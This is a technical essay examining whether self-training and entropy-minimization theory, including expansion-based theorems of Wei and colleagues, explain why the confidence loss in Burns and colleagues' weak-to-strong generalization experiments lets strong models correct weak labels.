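# Does self-training theory explain why a confidence loss helps strong models correct weak labels?

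## What is the confidence loss, and what needs explaining?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a capable machine-learning model trained on a less capable model's answers often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which describes experiments with language models at OpenAI. Their broader question was how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Because that is hard to study directly, they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system. Plain training on the small model's answers closed part of the performance gap between the two. On a set of language tasks, adding a term called the confidence loss to the training objective closed a good deal more. This term reinforces the large model's own predictions,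 even where they contradict the labels it is learning from.

The confidence loss resembles two older techniques. In self-training, a model labels data and then learns from its own labels. Entropy minimization pushes a model's predicted probabilities away from uncertainty without using labels. Both have a theoretical literature, including theorems about when a student ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from. Those theorems may apply to the language-model result, depending on exactly what Burns and colleagues trained and on what data.

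### Three models and a gap

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular task with a much smaller set of examples. Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, and 22 public datasets covering commonsense reasoning, ethics, sentiment, inference and other subjects. They turned every dataset into a binary classification task. For example, they split a multiple-choice science question into several examples, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model classifies the pair as right or wrong. They also balanced the classes, so guessing scores 50%.

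For each task, they split the training data in half, keeping questions that share a premise in the same half. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with the true labels. Its predictions on the second half are the weak labels. Because the weak supervisor had not trained on the second half, it could not repeat memorized answers there, so its mistakes reflect its limited ability. They then fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the second half using only the weak labels. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the same large model on true labels, which gives a rough ceiling for the student's performance.

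The weak labels are soft, meaning the student trains on the supervisor's probability that an answer is right, say 0.7, without rounding it to 0 or 1.

The yardstick is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a hypothetical example, the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions and the ceiling model on 80%, so the gap is 20 points. A student at 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and a student at 76% has a PGR of 0.8. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Because PGR is divided by the gap, it is less stable when the gap is small. If the supervisor and ceiling are two points apart, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

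More recent work still uses PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which used a small open-weights student and a smaller teacher, reports a PGR of 0.23 for two human researchers after seven days of work on existing methods, and 0.97 for a group of Claude models that continued from their work. (The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds in its headline that the results "vanished in production".) Neither figure can be compared directly with those of 2023, because PGR describes one pair of models on one kind of data. A high value for a small student on a chat dataset implies nothing about GPT-4 on science questions.

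### The loss

Let p be the student's predicted probability that an example is positive, and w the weak label, also a probability. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy between prediction and target,

CE(p, w) = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals w. Training on this alone is the naive baseline. To it Burns and colleagues added a second target, the self-label s. This is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if p lies above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. With a self-weight λ between 0 and 1, the confidence loss is

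L = (1 − λ) · CE(p, w) + λ · CE(p, s).

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes the second term simply as an auxiliary self-training loss.

The two terms collapse into one. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so collecting the coefficients of log p gives (1 − λ)w + λs, and collecting those of log(1 − p) gives one minus the same quantity. Hence

L = CE(p, (1 − λ)w + λs).

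The student is therefore trained by ordinary supervised learning on a mix of the weak label and its own rounded prediction. With λ at 0.5, a weak label of 0.3 and a self-label of 1 combine to 0.65. EleutherAI, a research group that later tried to replicate the gains, also describes the simplest form of this loss as averaging the two labels. It did not find the loss convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

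Burns and colleagues reset the threshold t in every batch, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the examples received a positive self-label, matching the balance of the classes. For unbalanced tasks, they recommend computing the share of positives from the weak labels instead. Balancing rules out one way the model could become confident, by labeling everything positive. They found that it had a small or neutral effect for most model pairs and datasets but improved results significantly in a few.

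The other is the schedule, in which λ rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Some warm-up looks necessary, because a model that has seen no labels has little information about which task it is being trained on, and its rounded guesses would mostly be noise. The weak labels establish the task first. The student's own predictions then gain weight, and they make up three quarters of the target for the largest students, which produced the headline result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) kept the same formula and settings in the peer-reviewed version of the paper.

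Later work has not always used this exact recipe. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents λ as a fixed weight, usually 0.5, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) lists the careful tuning of the warm-up among the method's drawbacks. The code released with the original paper, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), also differs from the recipe, as noted in its documentation. It sets the threshold from the average weak label in the batch, and its default weight is 0.5 with a warm-up over the first tenth of training. As written, the weight rises only to 0.05 during that tenth and then jumps to 0.5, instead of rising linearly. The code also treats the self-label as a constant, a detail the formula leaves open, so the student can lower its loss only by moving its predictions toward the target, not by shifting the threshold.

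### The gain

With naive fine-tuning, students on the language tasks beat their supervisors in almost every case. Burns and colleagues report a PGR above 20% even for very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. Adding the confidence loss made little difference or slightly hurt performance when supervisor and student were close in size, but it helped a great deal when the student was much larger. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR across the 22 tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

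That last comparison, the one people quote, comes from the most extreme pair of models. For GPT-4 under what they call a GPT-2-level supervisor, Burns and colleagues elsewhere report that naive training recovers about half of the gap, in which case the confidence loss would add about 30 percentage points instead of 55. The median also hides differences between tasks, and the loss did not help on some of them. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), places the resulting model's performance somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reports that the method does not work on the human preference data used to train ChatGPT.

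The result dates from 2023 and concerns yes-or-no classification by base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further as assistants. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test material, or something close to it, had probably appeared in the pretraining text.

### Why should accuracy rise at all?

Even the naive student's gain over its supervisor is odd, because cross-entropy to the weak label is smallest when the student reproduces that label, errors included. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, this should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The gain must therefore come from an incomplete fit to the weak labels, since the student starts from a pretrained model and makes a couple of passes through finite data.

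The confidence loss is also puzzling because the self-label is computed from the student's own prediction, so it adds no new information about the truth. It reinforces wrong predictions as strongly as right ones. In the headline setting, the self-label also has three times the weight of the weak label, so after the warm-up the combined target always stays on the self-label's side of one half. Training this way could easily have made the student more certain without making it more accurate.

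Some information about the true labels does enter indirectly. The threshold encodes the class balance, and Burns and colleagues chose their settings by checking accuracy against true labels, though only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets. Neither seems enough to explain the gain. Knowing that half of the answers are right does not reveal which half, and the gain appeared for GPT-4, which they had not used for tuning.

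The obvious source of the knowledge needed to correct weak labels is pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already represents most of these tasks well, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the confidence loss helps elicit it. In a binary task, whenever the rounded weak label and the self-label disagree, exactly one of them is right. Self-labels therefore improve the targets on balance only if the student, partway through training on flawed labels, is already right in more than half of those disagreements. The naive results make that believable, since students do outperform their supervisors, but they don't explain how a modest lead grows into a PGR of 80%. For that to happen, correct predictions have to spread to examples the student would otherwise get wrong, and do so faster than incorrect ones spread.

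Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as closely related to entropy minimization, citing Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), and similar to self-training. They add that two 2020 papers, one led by Yining Chen and one by Colin Wei, show that self-training can reduce the bias a student inherits from its supervisor. Chen also co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, but the connection to self-training theory takes up only one sentence in an appendix. Burns and colleagues do not derive the confidence loss from either paper's theorems or check whether language models satisfy the assumptions.

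The main idea behind Wei's paper is that a student can correct wrong labels by giving similar inputs the same answer. An input's neighborhood is the set of inputs that count as close to it, such as paraphrases of a question or nearby points in the model's internal representation. Suppose a question has five phrasings, and the weak supervisor labels four correctly and one incorrectly. A student that gives all five the same answer cannot match every label, so it fits them best by agreeing with the four. It then overrules the fifth label without being told which labels are true. Removing errors in the initial labels through self-training in this way is called correction.

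If the supervisor instead gets four of the five wrong, the same student, under the same pressure to be consistent, settles on the wrong answer and drops the one correct label. Further training on its own predictions then makes it more confident in the mistake. This is confirmation, in which self-training entrenches the errors it started from. The formula for the confidence loss and the rise in confidence are the same in both cases. The cases differ in whether the wrong weak labels are scattered among correctly labeled neighbors or clustered together.

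## What does the loss do to a single example?

To find out what the confidence loss contributes, we can follow a single example through training as if no others existed. If a wrong weak label still gets corrected, the loss itself did the correcting; otherwise, correction depends on something outside the loss. The calculations below start from the formula of Burns and colleagues and are original except where attributed to a source.

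### Where an example comes to rest

A binary classifier computes a raw score z, called the logit, and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training moves the logit in whichever direction lowers the loss, at a rate proportional to the slope. For cross-entropy with a target q, the slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the two factors cancel and leave p − q. The target in the confidence loss is the mix of weak label w and self-label s. With s held constant, this gives

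∂L/∂z = p − [(1 − λ)w + λs].

The push on the logit is the negative of this slope, that is, the target minus p. It vanishes when p reaches the target. Since the target depends on the self-label, there are two places where that could happen:

- p = (1 − λ)w + λ, if the self-label is 1
- p = (1 − λ)w, if the self-label is 0

Each is a true resting point only if it lies on the side of the threshold that produces its self-label.

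Suppose the weak supervisor gives an example a 10% chance of being positive, so w = 0.1, and the threshold t is 0.5. With λ at 0.75, a student that disagrees has a target of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.775 and settles there. A student that agrees settles at 0.025, which makes it more confident than its supervisor. Both states are stable. The loss can also lower confidence, since a disagreeing student that starts at 0.9 drifts down to 0.775.

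With λ at 0.25, the disagreeing student's target would be 0.325, below the 0.5 threshold. As p falls toward this target, it crosses 0.5, the self-label flips to 0, and the target drops to 0.075, slightly below the weak label. The student ends up predicting the same class as the supervisor.

A disagreement therefore survives only if (1 − λ)w + λ exceeds 0.5, which means

λ > (0.5 − w)/(1 − w).

This critical weight is about 0.44 for w = 0.1. (For weak labels above one half, replace w with 1 − w.) It rises with the supervisor's confidence, from about 0.17 at w = 0.4 to 0.495 at w = 0.01, but never exceeds 0.5. Burns and colleagues used a weight of 0.75 for their largest students, so every disagreement is stable, however confident the supervisor is. At the weight of 0.5 they used for the others, disagreements with a confident supervisor are only barely stable. With w = 0.01, for example, the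 student's prediction settles at 0.505, and a small disturbance from other examples could push it below 0.5.

In the actual recipe, the threshold is the median of the batch, so t replaces 0.5 in the numerator and changes from batch to batch. This introduces a few errors, because Burns and colleagues trained in batches of 32, and a random batch rarely contains exactly 16 positives. Even a student that ranked every positive above every negative would get about two wrong self-labels per batch on average, always on the examples nearest the threshold.

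### What decides the side

Once λ has risen past the critical weight, the loss by itself keeps the student on whichever side it is already on. The gradient doesn't depend on the true label, so correction has to come from the student's starting point and the parameters that all examples share.

The self-training literature has a version of this result for whole datasets. In the usual procedure, a classifier trained on a few labeled examples assigns pseudo-labels to part of the unlabeled data, learns from them and repeats the process. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey *Self-Training* that pseudo-labeling everything in the first round would yield a classifier that performs just like the initial one. Algorithms therefore tend to begin with the most confident predictions, on the assumption that most mistakes lie near the decision boundary. The confidence loss instead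 assigns a self-label to every example in every batch, including those on which the student is close to guessing.

The starting point is especially important under the training schedule of Burns and colleagues. They trained for two passes through the data, so the warm-up of λ takes only two fifths of one pass. For the largest students, λ passes 0.5 after about a quarter of a pass, when the student has not yet trained on roughly three quarters of the examples. Its first self-labels for those examples reflect pretraining and what it has learned from other examples, not their own weak labels. Freezing these early predictions is useful if they are mostly right where the supervisor is wrong.

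Shared parameters are the other route. To first order, a training step of size η on example j changes the logit of example i by

Δzᵢ = η · Kᵢⱼ · (qⱼ − pⱼ),

where qⱼ is the target for example j. Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the two logits' gradients with respect to the model's weights, and it is large when the model treats the two examples alike. Studying one example in isolation amounts to setting Kᵢⱼ to zero for every other example. When it is not zero, a push on one example also moves its neighbors, for better or worse.

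Suppose four of the five phrasings of the question in the earlier example have a weak label of 0.9, and the fifth has a mistaken 0.1. If the student can only give all five the same probability, plain cross-entropy leads it to the average, 0.74. Adding self-labels with λ at 0.75 moves that probability to 0.935. This makes the student more confident, but plain cross-entropy had already corrected the mistake on the fifth phrasing.

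Real students can also learn something specific to each phrasing, and with enough training on the weak labels alone, the prediction for the fifth phrasing would move back toward 0.1. The self-label can keep that prediction on the correct side once the other four phrasings have moved it there. It also pushes an undecided example strongly toward whichever side it is on, and through Kᵢⱼ that push reaches similar examples that are still on the other side.

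Two measurements by Burns and colleagues fit the idea that the loss preserves early disagreements. Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less often than naive students did, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. The single-example analysis predicts the lower agreement, but not that the extra disagreements would fall mostly on the supervisors' errors. That pattern must reflect what the students already had right.

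The second measurement is how much PGR rises when training stops at the best point according to the true labels instead of the weak labels. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the gain was 15 percentage points with naive training but only about 5 with the confidence loss. Evidently, the naive student improves and then loses part of that improvement by fitting the supervisor's errors, and the confidence loss preserves more of it.

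### Self-labels are not quite entropy minimization

Entropy minimization comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a few examples have trusted labels and many have none. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed fitting the labeled examples as usual while penalizing uncertain predictions on the unlabeled ones. For two classes, the penalty is the entropy

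H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. They treat self-training as the special case in which the penalty has a weight of one. They expected smaller weights to limit the influence of unlabeled data, and a slowly rising weight to help the optimization avoid poor solutions. The warm-up in the confidence loss follows a similar pattern.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the idea to neural networks in a form much closer to the confidence loss. For each unlabeled example, the method uses the network's most probable class as the target and recomputes it at every weight update. The weight on these pseudo-labels in the loss rises from zero to three times the weight on the labeled data, the same ratio that Burns and colleagues use for their largest students. With 600 labeled images of handwritten digits, the method cut the test error from 8.57%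 to 5.03% and the entropy on the unlabeled images from 0.035 to 0.007. Lee describes it as in effect equivalent to entropy regularization.

The two methods share a direction, since with a threshold of 0.5 both push p away from one half. They differ in force. The push from a self-label of 1 is 1 − p. The push from entropy is p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), with a natural logarithm. Without any weak label, and with each term at full weight, they compare as follows:

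| Student's probability p | Push from self-label | Push from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A self-label pushes hardest on examples the student is undecided about, where the label is also most likely to be wrong. An entropy loss has almost no effect on those examples and pushes hardest when the student's confidence is around 0.82.

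This matters when the weak label disagrees with the student. With w = 0.1, replacing the self-label term with an entropy penalty of the same weight raises the critical weight from 0.44 to about 0.76. At a weight of 0.5, self-labels therefore preserve every disagreement, while an entropy penalty preserves none. Even at a weight of 0.8, a student that starts at 0.6 moves back to the supervisor's answer, because the entropy penalty's push is too weak at that point to prevent it.

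Burns and colleagues also tried an entropy term and another penalty on predictions near 0.5. Both helped in preliminary experiments that trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, but they generally did worse than the confidence loss in full fine-tuning. The reason may be a difference in how strongly each loss pushes predictions, though Burns and colleagues did not fully tune every method.

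EleutherAI also tested an entropy version of the loss, which uses the student's unrounded prediction p as the self-label. The auxiliary term is then CE(p, p), which equals the entropy H(p). It only acts like an entropy penalty in training if the gradient also flows through the target. If that flow is blocked, as it is for the rounded self-label in the code released by Burns and colleagues, the term's gradient on the logits is p − p, which is zero. Neither the entropy version nor the original loss convincingly beat plain cross-entropy in EleutherAI's experiments, so the two losses' different effects on a single example did not lead to a clear difference in accuracy at that scale.

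A loss can also help without making disagreements stable. Burns and colleagues tried another loss whose target is the product of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. If the student is at 0.8 and the weak label is 0.1, the target is about 0.31. This target always pulls the student toward the supervisor's answer, so no disagreement can be stable. Yet in preliminary experiments this loss consistently beat the naive baseline on two language tasks, though it fell well short of the confidence loss. It may have helped because it corrects confident disagreements slowly. For a student at 0.99 and the same weak label, the product loss pushes the logit down with a force of 0.07, compared with 0.89 for plain cross-entropy. Over two passes through the data, losing a confident disagreement that slowly may be nearly as good as keeping it.

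### The low-density assumption

Any confident labeling has low entropy, whether it is right or wrong, so entropy minimization needs a further assumption to improve accuracy. Grandvalet and Bengio point out that unlabeled data give a classifier no information about the labels unless the modeler assumes some link between an input's location and its class. They assume that the classes overlap little. The geometric version of this, called the low-density assumption, is that class boundaries should run where data are sparse.

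Film reviews ordered from scathing to enthusiastic might include many at either end and few in the middle. A smooth classifier's predicted probability rises gradually from 0 to 1, so its predictions near the boundary are uncertain. If the boundary lies among the enthusiastic reviews, many predictions are uncertain and the total entropy is high. Moving the boundary to the sparse middle lowers the entropy. It also improves accuracy if the middle is where opinion changes from negative to positive.

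The argument depends on smoothness. If a model could change its answer abruptly between neighboring reviews, its boundary could pass through a dense cluster of reviews while the model stayed confident about every one of them. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore added a penalty that keeps the classifier smooth. As with self-labels, the benefit comes from the connections between examples, and the confidence term does little on its own.

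They simulated data with two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class, and compared a classifier that ignored the unlabeled data with one that minimized entropy on it. Averaged over 75 setups, minimizing entropy reduced the error from 14.9% to 14.1%. The error was 10.4% when every example had its true label. Unlabeled data helped most when the classes were well separated.

They then broke the assumption by running the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. Entropy minimization still performed about as well as training on the labeled data alone, because cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out labeled examples, had chosen a weight close to zero for the entropy term.

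A dataset of face photographs gave a more natural example of the same problem. The task was to recognize facial expressions, but the dataset had several pictures of each person, and the images clustered by person instead of by expression. Grandvalet and Bengio suggest that methods relying on nearby images did badly because they matched the person.

Cross-validation could protect the simulated classifier because its labels were correct. It doesn't offer the same protection with a weak supervisor's labels, because a student scores best on them by copying the supervisor, mistakes included. The score penalizes the student equally for correcting one of the supervisor's errors and for introducing a new one.

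## When can a student correct wrong labels it is trained on?

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, training a deep network to make consistent predictions on similar inputs can make it more accurate than its labels. Burns and colleagues cite this paper, which was first released in 2020. Earlier proofs had mainly covered linear models. The paper's main theorem applies when fewer than a third of the labels in each class are wrong and every small group of inputs has many neighbors within its own class. The guaranteed improvement is larger when the classes overlap less.

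### From co-training to expansion

The condition on neighbors, called expansion, comes from work on co-training, a method for data in which each example has two separate views. The standard example is a professor's home page, which a classifier can recognize from either its text or the links to it. A few labeled pages are enough to train a rough classifier on each view. When the link classifier is confident about a page and the text classifier is not, the link classifier's answer becomes a training label for the text classifier, and vice versa.

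In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang worked out how the two views must be related for co-training to keep making progress. If both classifiers are always confident about the same pages, neither can supply the other with new labels. Their expansion condition rules this out. It requires that the positive pages on which exactly one classifier is confident always amount to at least a fixed fraction of those on which both are, or of those on which neither is, whichever group is smaller. They proved that co-training then reaches any desired accuracy, given suitable learning algorithms, and that some such condition is close to necessary. Earlier proofs had required the views to be independent given the label, or nearly so.

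Balcan and colleagues' proof assumes that a classifier is never confident but wrong, and no weak supervisor is guaranteed to meet that condition. To test the effect of errors, they simulated 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view. They linked every cluster to three in the other view, and each link had a 10%, 1% or 0.1% chance of leading to the opposite class. Starting from a few positive clusters, they let the label "positive" spread along the links. Accuracy rose at first, as the label reached more of the positives, and then fell as it spread through the negatives. Good connections therefore spread wrong labels as readily as correct ones, so a theory of correction must include something that limits the spread of errors.

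### Neighborhoods

Wei and colleagues keep the expansion condition and allow the labels to be wrong. They begin with the transformations of an input x that should leave its class unchanged. For an image, these might be crops or small changes to the pixels. The set B(x) contains every point within a small distance r of some such altered version of x. Two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap:

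N(x) = {x′ : B(x) and B(x′) have a point in common}.

For text, B(x) could be the set of acceptable rewordings of a question x. Two questions would then be neighbors if they share an acceptable rewording. The neighborhood N(V) of a set V contains every neighbor of its members.

Let Pᵢ(V) be the share of class i that lies in V. The class satisfies (a, c_W)-expansion if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a has

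Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min(c_W · Pᵢ(V), 1).

With c_W = 4, any group containing 5% of the class has a neighborhood containing at least 20% of it. The neighborhood includes the group itself, so at least 15% of the class must be neighbors outside the group. The condition applies to every group up to size a, so a single isolated group violates it. If the sarcastic film reviews in the negative class had no neighbors except one another, their neighborhood would be no larger than the group itself, and c_W could not exceed 1.

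The inconsistency R(G) of a classifier G is the share of inputs x for which G's prediction changes somewhere in B(x). The separation error μ is an upper bound on the same quantity for the true labels, which is the share of inputs that an allowed transformation can move into another class. A rewording tool that occasionally dropped the word "not" would raise μ. More aggressive transformations raise c_W by enlarging the neighborhoods, but they can also raise μ.

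The simplest example Wei and colleagues give is a mixture of Gaussians. Each class is a round cloud in d dimensions with variance 1/d in every direction. An allowed transformation moves a point by at most 1/(2√d), so neighbors lie within 1/√d of each other, which is one standard deviation along any line. A classical result on Gaussians shows that, among sets of a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) has the smallest neighborhood. Adding its neighbors moves the cut outward by one standard deviation. A half-space containing half of the cloud therefore grows to contain 84% of it, a factor of 1.68, and smaller half-spaces grow by larger factors. Other sets grow at least as much as half-spaces of the same probability, so the cloud satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion.

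### Why the training sample need not expand

Expansion is a property of the population, meaning all the inputs that could occur. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 dimensions, neighbors are at most 0.01 apart, while two randomly drawn points of the same class are typically about 1.4 apart, so no two examples in a training set of any realistic size are neighbors. Grouping the training points by distance would not recover the classes either, because the centers of two classes may be only a few hundredths apart.

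The theory still applies because a neural network learns a rule that covers inputs it has never seen. Wei and colleagues penalize the network for changing its answer around each training example. If its answers are stable there by a sufficient margin, standard generalization results imply that they are also stable around most unseen inputs. When a network can separate the classes by a large margin, the number of unlabeled examples needed grows polynomially with the dimension. Methods that compare training examples directly need the neighbors to be in the sample, which requires a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension.

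For the question with five phrasings, this means the four correctly labeled phrasings do not all have to appear in the training data. The supervisor has to label them correctly if given them, and the student has to treat all five alike.

### The theorem for wrong labels

Suppose the weak supervisor mislabels a share ε of every class. (If the rate differs between classes, ε is the highest rate.) The theorem requires ε to be below one third and c_W to be above 3 for all sets up to a share ε of their class. Let c be c_W, capped at 1/ε because a neighborhood cannot be larger than the class that contains it.

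Let D(G) be the share of inputs on which the student G disagrees with the weak labels. The student minimizes

(c + 1)/(c − 1) · D(G) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(G),

a weighted sum of disagreement and inconsistency. Wei and colleagues prove that its error on the true labels is then at most

2/(c − 1) · ε + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

Most of the proof establishes a lemma that every classifier's true error is at most its objective value minus ε. The student minimizes the objective, and the true labeling is one of the candidates, so the student's objective value is no higher than the true labeling's. The true labeling disagrees with exactly a share ε of the weak labels, and its inconsistency is below μ. Putting these values into the objective and subtracting ε gives the theorem's bound on the student's error.

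### The counting argument

The lemma is proved by counting disagreements. Suppose one class has 1,000 questions, 250 of which have a wrong weak label, and c is 4. Suppose also, as in the proof sketch by Wei and colleagues, that the student is perfectly consistent and contradicts 250 weak labels, the same number as the true answers do.

Suppose the student repeats 100 of the supervisor's mistakes. By expansion, the neighborhood of those 100 questions contains at least 400 questions of the same class. Neighbors share an allowed transformation, so a perfectly consistent student must give all 400 the same wrong answers. No more than 250 of them can have a wrong weak label, so the student contradicts at least 150 correct labels, which is more than the 100 disagreements it avoids by repeating the mistakes. It also contradicts the 150 wrong labels it did not repeat, which brings the total to at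 least 300 disagreements, above the 250 allowed.

If it repeats n mistakes, the same count gives at least

(4n − 250) + (250 − n) = 3n

disagreements, so n can be at most 83. The student may also get some questions wrong that the supervisor got right. Since it has 250 disagreements in all and spends 250 − n of them on the supervisor's mistakes, exactly n are left over for correct labels. Its errors therefore come to at most 2n, or about 16.7% of the class, compared with 25% for the supervisor. With letters in place of the numbers, this is 2ε/(c − 1).

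The same arithmetic explains why c must exceed 3. At c = 3, the student could repeat 125 mistakes and add 125 of its own, for a total of 250, so the bound would not guarantee any improvement. The full proof also covers students that are not perfectly consistent, by treating every input with an unstable answer as a possible error. This is why the objective includes R and the bound includes μ.

Wei and colleagues show that the proof does not need every small set to expand. It is enough for sizable groups of mislabeled inputs to be outweighed by their correctly labeled neighbors of the same class. This condition is closer to the intuition that a student corrects scattered mistakes but not clustered ones. A supervisor that mislabels an entire cluster of similar inputs violates the condition, because the inputs in the middle of the cluster have no correctly labeled neighbors.

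The count above stops at the immediate neighbors, but a perfectly consistent student cannot stop there. The neighbors have neighbors of their own, which must also get the wrong answer, and so on through the class. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, make use of this. They do not trade inconsistency off against agreement with the labels. They admit only students whose inconsistency is at most μ, and among these they choose the one that agrees best with the teacher. When a single dataset serves for both training and testing, the error is at most

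max((c_W + 1)/(c_W − 1), 3) · 4μ/γ.

Here γ is the smallest margin by which the teacher's correct answers outnumber its most common wrong answer within any subpopulation, such as one breed within the class of dogs. As μ approaches zero, so does the student's error, even if the teacher is wrong 40% of the time. Expansion needs to hold only within each subpopulation, and any factor above 1 is enough, but it must hold for sets up to half the subpopulation's size. The margin must also be positive in every subpopulation, so the guarantee does not cover a breed that the teacher mostly gets wrong, or the question for which the supervisor mislabels four phrasings out of five.

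The constants in the bound of Cai and colleagues are large, however. If the teacher is wrong on a quarter of every subpopulation and c_W is at least 2, the bound equals 24μ. This is lower than the other theorem's bound, which is 16.7% plus a term in μ, only if μ is below about 0.8%. At μ = 3% the bound is 72%, so it doesn't guarantee that the student improves on its teacher.

### How much overlap the guarantee can bear

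Wei and colleagues' bound is also sensitive to μ. The table shows the bound for the best possible case, where the classes are so well connected that c reaches its cap of 1/ε.

| Weak error ε | Largest c | Bound if μ = 0 | Bound if μ = 1% | Bound if μ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| 25% | 4 | 16.7% | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 25.7% | 28.6% | 34.3% |

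A supervisor with 25% error produces a student with at most 16.7% error if no transformation crosses a class boundary. If 3% of inputs have a transformation that does, the bound rises to 24.7%, so the theorem guarantees almost no improvement. The guarantee is also much stronger for better supervisors. With no such crossings, the student is guaranteed to correct more than three quarters of the supervisor's mistakes when the supervisor has 10% error, but only a seventh when it has 30% error. The theorem does not cover a supervisor that is right on 60% of the questions, like the one in the earlier PGR example.

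The bound equals the supervisor's own error when μ = ε(c − 3)/(2c). With c at its cap, this break-even point is ε(1 − 3ε)/2, which peaks at 1/24 when ε = 1/6. So the theorem does not guarantee any improvement once μ reaches about 4.2%, however well connected the classes are. The bound is only an upper limit, so the student's error may still be far lower.

Even in the Gaussian example, large neighborhoods conflict with small overlap. When two of the clouds are six standard deviations apart, a flat boundary halfway between them classifies nearly 99.9% of points correctly. With the original transformations, only 0.6% of points can cross the boundary, but c_W is about 2.5 for sets of up to a quarter of a class, which is too low for a supervisor with 25% error. Wei and colleagues suggest tripling the radius to meet the requirement. This raises c_W to almost 4, but it also raises μ to 6.7%. The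 bound is then 35%, which is worse than the supervisor's error even though the problem is very easy. With the clouds ten standard deviations apart, μ is negligible even at the larger radius, and the bound returns to about 17%.

### A theorem without labels

Wei and colleagues have another theorem for a student that sees no labels at all. It simply minimizes its inconsistency R(G), subject to a floor on how often it predicts each class. The floor is necessary because a student that answered "positive" to everything would be perfectly consistent. Each predicted class must cover a share of inputs larger than max(2/(c_W − 1), 2) · R(G), and each true class must be larger than the same multiple of μ. If c_W is above 1 for all sets up to half of a class, the student's error is then at most

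max(c_W/(c_W − 1), 2) · μ.

This error doesn't depend on which class name each group gets. A student trained without labels may separate positive from negative reviews correctly but can't tell which group is positive, so someone has to match the groups to the classes afterward. In the Gaussian example, c_W is 1.5, so the bound is 3μ. When μ is 3%, the bound is 9%, well below the 24.7% for a student with the same μ and a supervisor that is wrong 25% of the time.

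Throwing the labels away improves the guarantee because wrong labels reward the student for certain mistakes. Without labels, the student gains nothing by splitting a class in two. The smaller part has neighbors on the other side of the split, and in every such pair at least one input has an unstable answer, so a factor slightly above 1 is enough to penalize the split. With wrong labels, the neighbors must be numerous enough to outweigh the reward, which is why the factor is 3.

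The lower factor requires expansion to hold for sets up to half of a class, while the theorem with weak labels requires it only for sets as small as the supervisor's share of mistakes. The label-free bound also requires the student's inconsistency to be low, whereas the lemma for weak labels covers any student. Wei and colleagues note that under the stronger expansion condition, a student trained on weak labels would have a similarly good guarantee if its inconsistency is low. It would then need the labels mainly to name the classes. The floor roughly corresponds to the balanced threshold of the confidence loss.

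### Evidence from images

Measuring expansion directly requires the whole population, and a dataset is only a sample of it. Wei and colleagues therefore used the output of BigGAN, a network that can generate unlimited images, as the population. They generated 1,000 images for each of ten broad classes, such as dogs, birds and trucks, and trained a classifier that labeled 93.74% of new ones correctly. Then, for each of 200 further images per class, they searched BigGAN's possible outputs for a similar image that the classifier got wrong.

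For 20% of the images, a misclassified image was found within a fixed distance, and the two looked very much alike. Misclassified images make up 6.26% of the population, so their neighborhood is about 3.2 times as large as the set of those images, slightly more than the theorem requires. In a sample of 100,000 generated images, the nearest images were much farther away, as expected if expansion holds in the population but not in the training sample.

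This is encouraging, but it is far from a full check of the assumption. The factor of 3.2 is for the full set of mistakes, while the definition also covers every subset of them. The factor also depends on the distance within which two images count as neighbors, and Wei and colleagues report no estimate of μ at the distance they used. If we still use 3.2 as c, the bound on the student's error is 5.7% when μ is zero, and a μ of 0.2% would cancel the gain.

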